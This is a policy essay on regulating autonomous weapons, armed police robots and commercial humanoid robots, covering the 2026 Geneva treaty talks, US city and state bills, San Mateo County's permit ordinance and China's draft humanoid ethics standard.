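The new content regulates everything else. States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission through machine learning without human intervention. It should also be possible to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it should contain a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall could comply by destroying itself at the end of its flight.

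In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft of July 2026 a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase that also appears in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The second would limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but a machine may still treat it as one when it carries shoppers in the afternoon. Earlier drafts had included a similar limit on targets.

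### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group finished its work in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, said that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. According to Tan, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed in a closed meeting on the last day, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the result as a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

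The decision about a treaty fell to the convention's review conference in November. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand pushed hardest for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. A more modest proposal set a deadline of 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

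Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a March Reuters report in ThePrint. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the opposing view that new rules must close gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Türkiye also opposed a binding treaty. It said that references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

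The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The newsletter article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave ground during the last night. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected this wording, and by half past three the proposal was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions. The conference adopted this version.

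Reports differ on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny emphasises Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States in its headline. Løvold's account suggests both reports are partly right, because the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week and Russia made the final refusal.

Supporters could now negotiate the treaty in another forum, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could adopt it without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country.

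### Arguments for a ban

The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot appreciate what it means to kill someone. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should not die because a program matched them to a target profile, without anyone considering whether to spare them. Critics answer that artillery shells cannot consider this either. But someone decides to fire a shell at a particular place and moment. The dignity argument gives no reason to forbid a gun that shoots down missiles, so it supports the Red Cross's proposal better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

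Robert Sparrow raised the problem of responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon chooses targets in ways that neither its programmer nor its commander could have predicted, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and punishing the machine is pointless. Under the Geneva draft, people remain responsible at all times because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A law can make a commander liable for launching an unpredictable weapon, but this is fair only if the commander could have known the risk and limited it. The draft's position therefore depends on the restrictions of area, time and target that the talks failed to make binding.

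Proliferation is the most practical worry. Autonomous weapons need no rare material, and the Red Cross warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them. Autonomy also removes the restraint of needing many people to carry out a large attack. An attack with a thousand remotely piloted drones needs roughly a thousand pilots, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, whereas a handful of people could launch a thousand autonomous drones. A treaty could reduce the number of mass-produced weapons that armies lose, sell or give away, though it would not stop someone from building a single armed drone out of hobby parts.

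If states used these weapons in war, police might want them too. The Red Cross considers police use of them likely incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

### Arguments against a ban

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire in doubtful cases because it doesn't have to protect its own life. If that proved true, a ban would lead to avoidable civilian deaths, just as a ban on safe driverless cars would.

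The comparison with cars fails in one respect, because a better weapon may lead to many more strikes, whereas a better car does not lead to many more journeys. A weapon that kills half as many civilians per strike but leads to three times as many strikes kills 50 per cent more civilians in total. There is some reason to expect more strikes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, along with reports of civilian casualties. The AI in those strikes helped to choose targets, so the reports do not show what autonomous weapons would do. Nobody has published a comparison of civilian deaths per strike that could test Arkin's prediction.

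A second objection is that nobody can define the weapons well enough to ban them. A definition could be so broad that it covers the guns that defend ships against missiles, or so narrow that it covers nothing. Hepworth and colleagues recall that China supported a ban in 2018 but defined the weapons by implausible criteria, one being that nobody could stop the weapon after launch. That would have exempted any weapon with an off switch. The Geneva draft defines the weapons more sensibly, but leaves room to exclude "certain types of systems" later. The difficulty of defining the weapons is a reason to prohibit a specific use, such as attacks on people, instead of autonomy in general.

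Verification is the hardest of these problems. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. An army could install the forbidden software the night before an attack. Inspectors could examine records after a suspicious strike, but only if the army kept them and handed them over. Supporters of a ban note that the mine treaty has led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines despite fairly weak verification. Yet Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left that treaty because they fear Russia, so a ban without strong verification may hold only while its members feel safe.

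### Whether a ban would hold back civilian robots

Some opponents also say that a ban would slow down useful robotics. They are right that civilian and military robots use largely the same technology. A drone estimates its position from satellites, motion sensors and camera images, and recognises objects with a network trained on labelled pictures. If engineers replace the pictures of diseased trees with pictures of armoured vehicles, most of the code can stay the same. Hepworth and colleagues also say that searching for weeds in a field or survivors after a disaster is similar enough to military surveillance for the knowledge to transfer with little modification.

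Technology moves between military and civilian robotics in both directions. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, later started the Google project that became Waymo. Hobbyists and toy makers developed much of the cheap drone technology now used at the front in Ukraine.

Campaigners reply that a ban can apply to the weapon without restricting the research. The Geneva definition supports this argument, since it covers only systems that include "one or more weapons", which excludes an orchard drone, however well it navigates. In a 2015 open letter, thousands of AI and robotics researchers said they feared that autonomous weapons would provoke a public backlash against AI in general, and noted that chemists and biologists had supported bans on weapons from their own fields.

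The reply is weaker if a treaty also forbids development, as the Red Cross's proposed clause would. A military-funded university laboratory that teaches a drone to recognise people under trees might be developing a rescue tool or a weapon, and may not know which. A cautious university might drop the project.

Earlier bans offer some evidence of how large such effects are.

- In 1995 a new protocol to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Laser eye surgery and lidar both spread widely afterwards. This doesn't prove that the ban cost nothing, but any cost was too small to be visible in the growth of either field.
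- The Chemical Weapons Convention did cause a measurable nuisance. Saxitoxin is a potential weapon, but laboratories also need it to test shellfish for poison. Countries had to announce each transfer 30 days ahead, which delayed small shipments. In 1999 the members waived the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams.
- A larger cost came from American security laws of 2001 and 2002 that restricted who could possess dangerous microbes. Dias and colleagues (2010) found that research on anthrax and Ebola produced two to five times fewer papers per dollar afterwards. Yet the field as a whole grew, because the government also spent much more on it.

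In these cases, the drawbacks came from controls on materials that civilians also use, and the ban on a weapon with a stated purpose had no visible drawbacks. The equivalent danger for robotics would be controls on components, which already exist. American export rules make it easier to sell a thermal camera abroad if it takes no more than nine frames a second, so manufacturers offer slower versions, which are less useful on a fast-moving robot that has to detect pedestrians at night.

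Two of the objections to a ban are therefore in tension. A treaty with little verification would hardly affect a company that makes crop drones, while letting inspectors examine navigation software would make the treaty more trustworthy but burden that company more. The claim about lost civilian benefits is thus a weak objection to the texts discussed in Geneva, and would become stronger only if governments added controls on sensors, software or research.

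### Public opinion in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues studied public opinion on military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand.

Respondents rated their support for six uses of AI, which varied in whether they were lethal and whether the AI advised a person, acted with a person involved in the decision, or acted autonomously. This design separates two possible objections that the phrase "killer robot" combines, one to any AI that helps to kill and the other to any AI that acts alone.

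People consistently preferred non-lethal to lethal uses, and their support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country studied, including the United States and China.

Across all six uses, the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. These are correlations, so they do not show that a better opinion of AI would cause anyone to accept its military use.

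The results give some support to governments that want to limit autonomous killing, but very little to anyone who wants to keep AI out of armies altogether. They also do not show how many people would still favour a limit if a rival army refused to accept one.

### San Francisco changes its mind

Police robots can be lethal without being autonomous. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives attached to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot. The ACLU of San Diego describes this as the first and only use of deadly force by robot in the United States. Many people objected even though an officer controlled the robot throughout, which would have satisfied every definition of meaningful human control.

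One objection to armed police robots is what the Policing Project calls dehumanization: officers may be quicker to use force against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. The organisation also warns that weapons can misfire and that outsiders can hack the robots. But Arkin's argument also applies here, since an officer who is not in danger has more time and less reason to shoot. A single killing is not enough evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

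In November 2022, state law required San Francisco to approve a policy for its police department's military-style equipment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged residents to oppose a draft that would let the police use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other option. Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that the city's supervisors approved the draft by 8 votes to 3. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later and banned deadly force by robot for the time being.

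The ban covers only killing, and a later board can lift it. In June 2026 EFF argued that other cities should go further, with laws that cover drones as well as ground robots, forbid less-lethal force such as pepper spray, tasers and deliberate collisions, and stop police from buying armed machines. It pointed to a company that planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn, which would crash into attackers or spray them with irritants. EFF also objected that whether police drones carry weapons currently depends on companies' own policies, which can change. The chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, had just disowned earlier statements that the company would stop the military from arming its products. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), which EFF published on 30 November, stresses that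 Americans have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots.

### A clause that spares bomb disposal and rescue

Bills to restrict armed robots differ in what they would prohibit. Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5444* would criminalise making, selling, possessing or operating a robot with a weapon, and defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill a person. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that the bill's supporters cite police and also criminals, such as a Tennessee man arrested while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb. A 2021 New York City bill, which Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model, would have forbidden police to arm robots or to use any robot in a way substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A New York State bill, still in committee,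 is the broadest. According to the summary in LegiList's *S 3049*, it would also prohibit unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury", and police robots used for surveillance.

Bomb disposal makes it difficult to write rules against armed police robots, because the robots use a disruptor, a barrel on the arm that fires water or a special round to break a bomb apart. Some disruptors also accept ordinary shotgun shells. In 2022, police in Oakland, California, considered keeping the option of loading theirs with live rounds for use against people, then dropped the plan.

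| Use | Massachusetts definitions | New York City bill | New York State bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carries explosives to a gunman, as in Dallas | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Drone without a weapon rams a suspect | Probably allowed | Forbidden if serious injury is likely | Forbidden |
| Disruptor fires water at a suspected bomb | Probably allowed, since its target is not a person | Unclear: is a disruptor a weapon? | Probably forbidden |
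| Heavy robot searches rubble for survivors | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it could injure someone |

The last row shows how a bill can accidentally block a useful robot. Any machine heavy enough to move concrete could hurt a person underneath it, so a bill that covers robots that may "potentially" hurt someone would include it. The New York City bill avoids this by requiring that serious injury be substantially likely.

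Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that an earlier Massachusetts bill contained an exception for bomb squads. Such an exception solves the problem of the disruptor, but it would also cover the Dallas robot, which belonged to a bomb squad. The exception should therefore depend on the robot's task, not on which unit owns it. A workable clause could have three parts.

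1. Police may not buy a robot or drone with a weapon, or fit one with anything designed or loaded to injure, incapacitate or kill a person.
2. Police may not use any robot or drone to injure or subdue a person, or in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious injury.
3. A robot may carry a tool for disabling explosives if the tool holds only charges made for that purpose, and officers may fire it only at a suspected device after clearing people from the area.

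The second part would have forbidden the killing in Dallas even if every component had come from the bomb squad's ordinary stock. A disruptor loaded with a shotgun shell breaks the first part even if no one fires it. An inspector can check for this by comparing the department's ammunition records with its bomb calls. The search robot needs no exception, even if it drags an unconscious person out of a fire, because it carries no weapon and is not meant to hurt or subdue anyone.

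This clause would still forbid a practice that some police value: using remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force. Police Magazine reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill over this practice because the bill had no exception for police. A legislature could add a fourth part to the clause, allowing tear gas against a barricaded suspect if officers have a warrant or a senior officer's approval. EFF would oppose that, and better drafting cannot resolve the disagreement because it is about policing. Robots that only carry a camera, a telephone or a bomb-disposal tool would remain legal either way. A ban may even protect them, because the Policing Project expects that a badly judged attempt to arm police robots could turn the public against the unarmed ones used for search and rescue.

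## Permits and design rules for humanoid robots

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with a head, two arms, and legs or a wheeled base. In the second half of 2026, San Mateo County in California and China's industry ministry both proposed rules for humanoids. The county would require businesses to get permits for certain robots and provide for the workers the robots replace. The ministry would require makers to design humanoids so that people do not mistake them for humans or become emotionally dependent on them. Neither proposal sets a maximum autonomy level, although an early version of the county's came close to setting one.

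### From humanoids to autonomous robots

The county's rules began with Ray Mueller, a member of its elected Board of Supervisors. *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Mueller got the idea from discussions of AI's effect on work and from news about humanoids in Asia. The proposal covered humanoids in commercial places such as restaurants and shops. Mueller feared that their batteries would catch fire, that they would behave unpredictably or get in the way during an evacuation, and that they would take service jobs, which would leave the county with more people to support and less tax revenue.

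Under Mueller's proposal, a business applying for a permit would have to show that its robot met disability-access and sanitation standards and had an emergency kill switch. The robot could not be under an active recall or have a pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person would have to supervise it on site at all times. This operator mandate is stricter than the European rule for autonomous machinery, which allows the supervisor to be elsewhere.

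The board approved Mueller's resolution unanimously on 11 August, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) reported. The resolution directed county staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026), but did not itself create any permits. One reason it gives is that California has no "comprehensive regulatory framework governing the commercial deployment and operation of humanoid robots". Mueller told KQED that the aim was not to prohibit the technology or even to put guardrails on it, and stressed the value of the data that permits would produce. His statement about guardrails is hard to reconcile with a kill switch and a permanent supervisor, which most people would call guardrails.

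On 15 September the board voted 4–0 for an ordinance with a different scope. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), a business would need a permit for a robot that runs on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, uses cameras or sensors, and works with some autonomy in a space accessible to workers or the public. The robot would no longer have to be humanoid. The ordinance would cover a self-driving floor scrubber but not a coffee-making arm that runs on mains electricity. TechSpot doesn't mention the kill switch or the on-site supervisor, so the ordinance may no longer include those conditions.

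The ordinance would apply only in unincorporated areas, which are outside any city or town, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Most of the county's residents live in its 20 cities and towns, where a shop could use the same robot without a county permit.

TechSpot reported that the ordinance still needed final adoption after the September vote and would take effect 30 days after adoption. An unrelated measure that the supervisors passed on a first vote also needed a second and final reading before it could take effect (San Mateo County, 2025). In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the supervisors had taken the final vote on the robot ordinance.

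### What replaced workers would get

With its application, a business would submit an Economic Impact Assessment and a Workforce Mitigation Plan. In the plan, it would agree to do one of three things for workers whose jobs the robots take:

- move them to other work with at least equal pay;
- give them 60 days' notice and severance pay;
- pay a "County Automation Impact Fee" into a fund for retraining.

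The business makes the choice, so a replaced worker would have no right to an equal-pay job. A shop with no other work for a shelf stocker will probably pay the severance or the fee, whichever is lower. Neither is likely to prevent many replacements unless the county sets it high. Four weeks' severance, for example, costs no more than the wages the shop saves in four weeks. The notice would help some workers, because California's existing 60-day notice law covers only mass layoffs at workplaces with 75 or more employees, not a small shop replacing one stocker.

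Only the first of the three options comes close to Pasquale's principle that robots should complement workers, and even under that option the new job may be unrelated to the robot.

The ordinance also uses the same definition for fire safety and employment, although the type of battery matters only for fire safety. A supermarket would therefore have duties to a cleaner it replaced with a battery-powered scrubber, but not to cashiers it replaced with self-checkout terminals, which plug into the wall. Businesses could also avoid these duties by waiting for workers to leave and then giving their work to robots. The county would have to rely on each applicant's estimate of job losses, and such estimates can differ widely, as they did in the dispute over driverless trucks.

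### China's draft ethics standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its draft standard at the start of December 2026. The draft is open for comment and would become mandatory once adopted. Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026), which quotes a BBC report at length, describes rules meant to curb "excessive emotional companionship". A humanoid would have to remind its users regularly that it is not human, and get consent before initiating physical contact. Users would be able to turn off its emotional modes with one click. Makers would have to keep essential safety and companionship functions available without a paywall.

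The ministry argues that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten people's dignity and their physical and mental wellbeing. It says humanoids are rapidly entering Chinese homes to help with elderly care, medical needs and childminding, and that current standards do not account for robots that simulate emotion. China makes more humanoids than any other country and expects to produce over 100,000 in 2026.

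The company UBTech had already drawn attention to the issue with the U1, a lifelike full-size humanoid it launched on 30 June. UBTech says the robot's software recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy. The cheapest version costs 119,800 yuan, or about $17,600. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported 13,361 advance orders, more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids that UBTech sold in all of 2025. Within days, two industry bodies issued an initiative on companion robots that called for clear ethical boundaries. UBTech responded to the concerns by saying that its robots offer emotional companionship but are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

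The ministry acknowledges that robot companionship can help people, especially older people, and does not want to abolish it. Regulators therefore need a way to tell when it becomes excessive. Two hours a day with a robot could harm a child who stops seeing friends but help a widower who would otherwise speak to nobody. The switch leaves this judgement to the user, which allows for differences between people, but someone who has become dependent on the robot is the least likely to press it.

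It also matters who counts as the user. In a care home this might be the resident, a nurse or the relative who paid for the robot. If any of them can turn off the emotional mode, a resident could lose a companion because someone else finds the attachment embarrassing.

### A block by country of origin

The United States has also restricted humanoids, but by where they are made. AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported on 28 July that the government had blocked new foreign-made advanced robots that month. The measure does not limit how autonomous a robot may be. It blocks a new foreign-made humanoid even if the robot needs a remote operator to walk, and does not stop an American company from selling a domestically made one that works unsupervised.

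It could still matter more to American buyers than any county permit, because it cuts them off from new products from the largest manufacturing country. According to AFP, most humanoids work in confined industrial spaces, such as car factories and warehouses, so the businesses that run these sites are likely to notice the loss of choice before households do.

### Which provisions limit autonomy

The table includes the conditions that Mueller proposed in August, since the final ordinance might contain them.

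| Provision | Limits autonomy | Limits capability | Protects jobs | Gives the user a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County: permit | No, though only robots with some autonomy need one | No | Only by producing data on job losses | No |
| County, August proposal: trained supervisor on site | Yes | No | Keeps someone at work near the robot | Yes, for the business |
| County, August proposal: kill switch | Lets a person end autonomous work | No | No | Yes |
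| County: equal-pay job, severance or fee | No | No | Yes, or compensates for the loss | No |
| China: reminders that the robot is not human | No | Slightly, since it cannot pass for a person | No | No |
| China: limits on encouraging dependence | No | Yes, in how it talks and behaves | No | No |
| China: consent before contact | Yes, for touching people | No | No | Yes |
| China: switch for emotional modes | No | Yes, when the user chooses | No | Yes |
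| China: no payment barriers | No | No | No | Keeps essential functions available |
| United States: block on foreign-made robots | No | No | Not directly | No |

China's consent rule is the most precise limit on autonomy in the table. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, it limits physical contact to level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves, but allows any level of autonomy for cleaning, carrying or route planning. The county's August proposal would have required a supervisor for everything the robot did, including work that could hurt nobody.

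The emotional-mode switch works differently. It removes a capability, the simulation of feeling, without changing how independently the robot carries out its chores.

### A shelf stocker by day and by night

Suppose a grocery shop in an unincorporated part of San Mateo County leases a humanoid to fill its shelves. During the day, an operator in another city steers it among the shoppers. After the shop closes at night, it works alone for eight hours. It can lift and place the same boxes on both shifts, so its capability stays the same while its autonomy level changes.

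The September ordinance should require a permit for this robot, but its wording may leave a gap. The robot works among people during the day, when it has little or no autonomy, and works alone at night, when it has a great deal. If officials apply the definition to each shift separately, the robot might never meet both parts of the definition at once. A two-legged humanoid balances itself even under remote control, though, and a strict official could count that as some autonomy. The simplest solution is to judge the machine and the building as a whole. An aisle is still a space accessible to workers at three in the morning, even when it is empty. Cal/OSHA took the opposite view of empty fields under California's tractor rule.

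Mueller's August conditions would affect the night shift most. The shop would have to keep a trained person on site, which at $20 an hour would cost $58,400 a year, as much as paying someone to stock the shelves. During the day, the shop would also have to train a member of staff, because the remote operator would not count as an on-site supervisor. That person could at least keep children away from the robot and help if it fell over.

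A kill switch is useful by day if it stops the robot safely. A two-legged robot collapses when it loses power. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack falling from nearly 5 metres. The switch therefore has to make the robot crouch or sit before the motors turn off. At night nobody is there to press a button on the robot's back, so the shop would need a remote or automatic stop.

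How the provisions on jobs apply depends on whose work the robot has taken. If it replaces a night stocker, the shop has to choose one of the three options. If it replaces a day stocker, the shop could argue that the remote operator took the job and the robot was only a tool. The stocker loses the job either way, since even a robot with very little autonomy can move local work to a place with lower wages. Limiting autonomy would therefore be an unreliable way to protect employment.

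If the shop were in China, the ministry's draft would hardly affect the night shift, when there is nobody for the robot to touch, mislead or befriend. During the day, the reminders that the robot is not human could even mislead people. When a shopper asks the humanoid for help and the operator answers through its loudspeaker, "I am not human" correctly describes the machine but not the person speaking. A notice that a person may be watching and listening would serve shoppers better. The consent rule would stop the robot from guiding a shopper by the elbow without consent, but it should not apply to accidental bumps, which ordinary safety design should address.

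The US block would keep out both shifts if the robot were a new foreign-made model, and neither if it were American.

### Evidence of fires and lost jobs

The evidence on fires comes from other products. At the August meeting, Richard Seguine of the firefighters' union told the supervisors that lithium-ion fires burn hotter and release more toxins than typical fires, and that crews need special equipment for them. Mueller pointed to fires in e-bikes, laptops and cars. These accounts are a good reason to think a robot's battery can be dangerous, but they do not show how often batteries in humanoid robots catch fire.

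A full-size humanoid's battery typically holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, roughly four times as much as an e-bike's and a small fraction of an electric car's. UBTech says such robots normally run for two to four hours on a charge, so the shelf stocker would need one to three recharges or battery swaps to get through the night. An unattended charger in a closed shop is probably a greater fire risk than a robot walking down an aisle. A design rule on batteries and chargers would address that risk directly. Since 2023, New York City has required the e-bikes sold in its shops to have certified batteries. A smoke detector could raise the alarm at much lower cost than a person on site, and without putting anyone near the fire.

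Mueller wants permit fees, rather than local taxes, to pay for the firefighting equipment. The principle is reasonable, but the fee could be very high while there are few robots. If the county bought equipment for $100,000 and issued 20 permits, each permit would cost $5,000, even though firefighters would probably use most of the equipment on e-bike and car fires.

Specialists disagree about how soon humanoids will take many jobs. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that robots able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away. He said humanoids walk and do backflips well but have poor motor skills, partly because their largest training dataset amounts to about one year of experience, compared with about 100,000 years for large language models. Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council replied, in effect, that trials have already begun in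 home cleaning, factories and warehouses.

Both may be right. In San Francisco, people can hire a humanoid from Tau Robotics to clean a home or office for $30 an hour, but remote operators supervise the cleaning, so the service does not show that the robot can do the work alone. Nor do China's production figures show that its 100,000 humanoids will be useful. If Goldberg is right, the ordinance's wider scope makes it more valuable, because wheeled robots already do paid work while humanoids are still being tested. The permits would also provide evidence on the question by recording which machines businesses use and which workers those machines replace.

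The planned records would be less useful for safety. Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI supported the county's resolution but told ABC7 San Francisco that it is hard to anticipate what could go wrong. A duty to report injuries, fires and near misses would help the county learn about problems that no applicant had foreseen. Checking for active recalls helps much less, because a new maker with ten robots in use will have no recalls and no pattern of failures, however dangerous its design.

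### Evidence of emotional dependence

Research on chatbots gives some support to the Chinese ministry's concern. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use as well as the reverse. A humanoid that can hug someone might create stronger attachments than text on a screen, but researchers have had little chance to test this, since UBTech planned to deliver its first U1 robots only in September.

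There is also evidence that companion robots help, although their emotional responses may contribute less than expected. In a trial of 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) gave some residents a robotic seal, some the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and others only their usual care. The working seal improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but its only advantage over the disabled seal was that residents engaged with it more. If the same is true of humanoids, many users would lose little if the emotional mode were turned off. However, a seal does not hold conversations, and a person who has talked to a robot every evening for a year might miss its voice far more.

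Reminders that a robot is a machine have the weakest support. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. A single anecdote proves little, but it illustrates how people can become attached to a machine without believing it is a person. Reminders would be more useful to young children and people with dementia who cannot tell the difference. They could also distress people with dementia, who may forget each reminder and be surprised by the next.

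### Costs for small makers and useful robots

Permits cost small companies more per robot. If the assessment, the plan and the fees for one site came to $5,000, a humanoid at Tau's price would have to work 167 hours to cover them. A retail chain that uses the same robot in a hundred shops can reuse most of the paperwork, but a start-up offering a shop a one-month trial would probably lose the customer. The cost would multiply if each of the county's cities adopted a slightly different form. A short application for small trials, and an agreement among cities to accept each other's safety checks, would avoid much of this cost. Mueller expects the state or federal government to regulate humanoids eventually, which could also replace the local rules with a single set.

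San Francisco's 2017 rules for delivery robots show how a permit system can become nearly a ban. Said and Evangelista (2017), in *San Francisco to robots*, reported that the city allowed three robots per company and nine in total, at no more than 3 miles an hour and with a human monitor. It confined them to industrial areas where almost nobody lived, which made it hard to test deliveries to customers. With so few robots, companies could also build up only a very short safety record. Reports of San Mateo County's ordinance mention no such cap, and without one a warehouse could add robots as its experience grew. Having a supervisor on site would be the most expensive condition for a warehouse that wanted to run robots overnight.

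China's ban on payment barriers would hurt makers of cheap robots most. If the companionship software costs 20 yuan a month to run, it will cost 1,200 yuan over five years. That is 1 per cent of the price of UBTech's cheapest U1, but 24 per cent of the price of a 5,000-yuan robot, whose maker might have planned to charge a subscription. The rule has a good purpose, since a company could otherwise raise the price once a lonely customer had become attached. But servers may still shut down if the company goes bankrupt. When the American start-up Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it warned families that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would probably stop working.

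For care robots, the consent rule needs the most careful drafting. A robot that helps someone out of bed and steadies them in the bathroom may touch them dozens of times a day. If it has to ask each time, many people will find it tiresome and begin to agree without thinking. It also cannot wait for an answer when someone starts to fall. The final standard could let people agree in advance to particular kinds of help, withdraw that agreement at any moment with a word or a push, and choose separately whether the robot may touch them in an emergency. For someone who can no longer decide, a relative or guardian might agree in advance, but the robot should still stop when the person pulls away.
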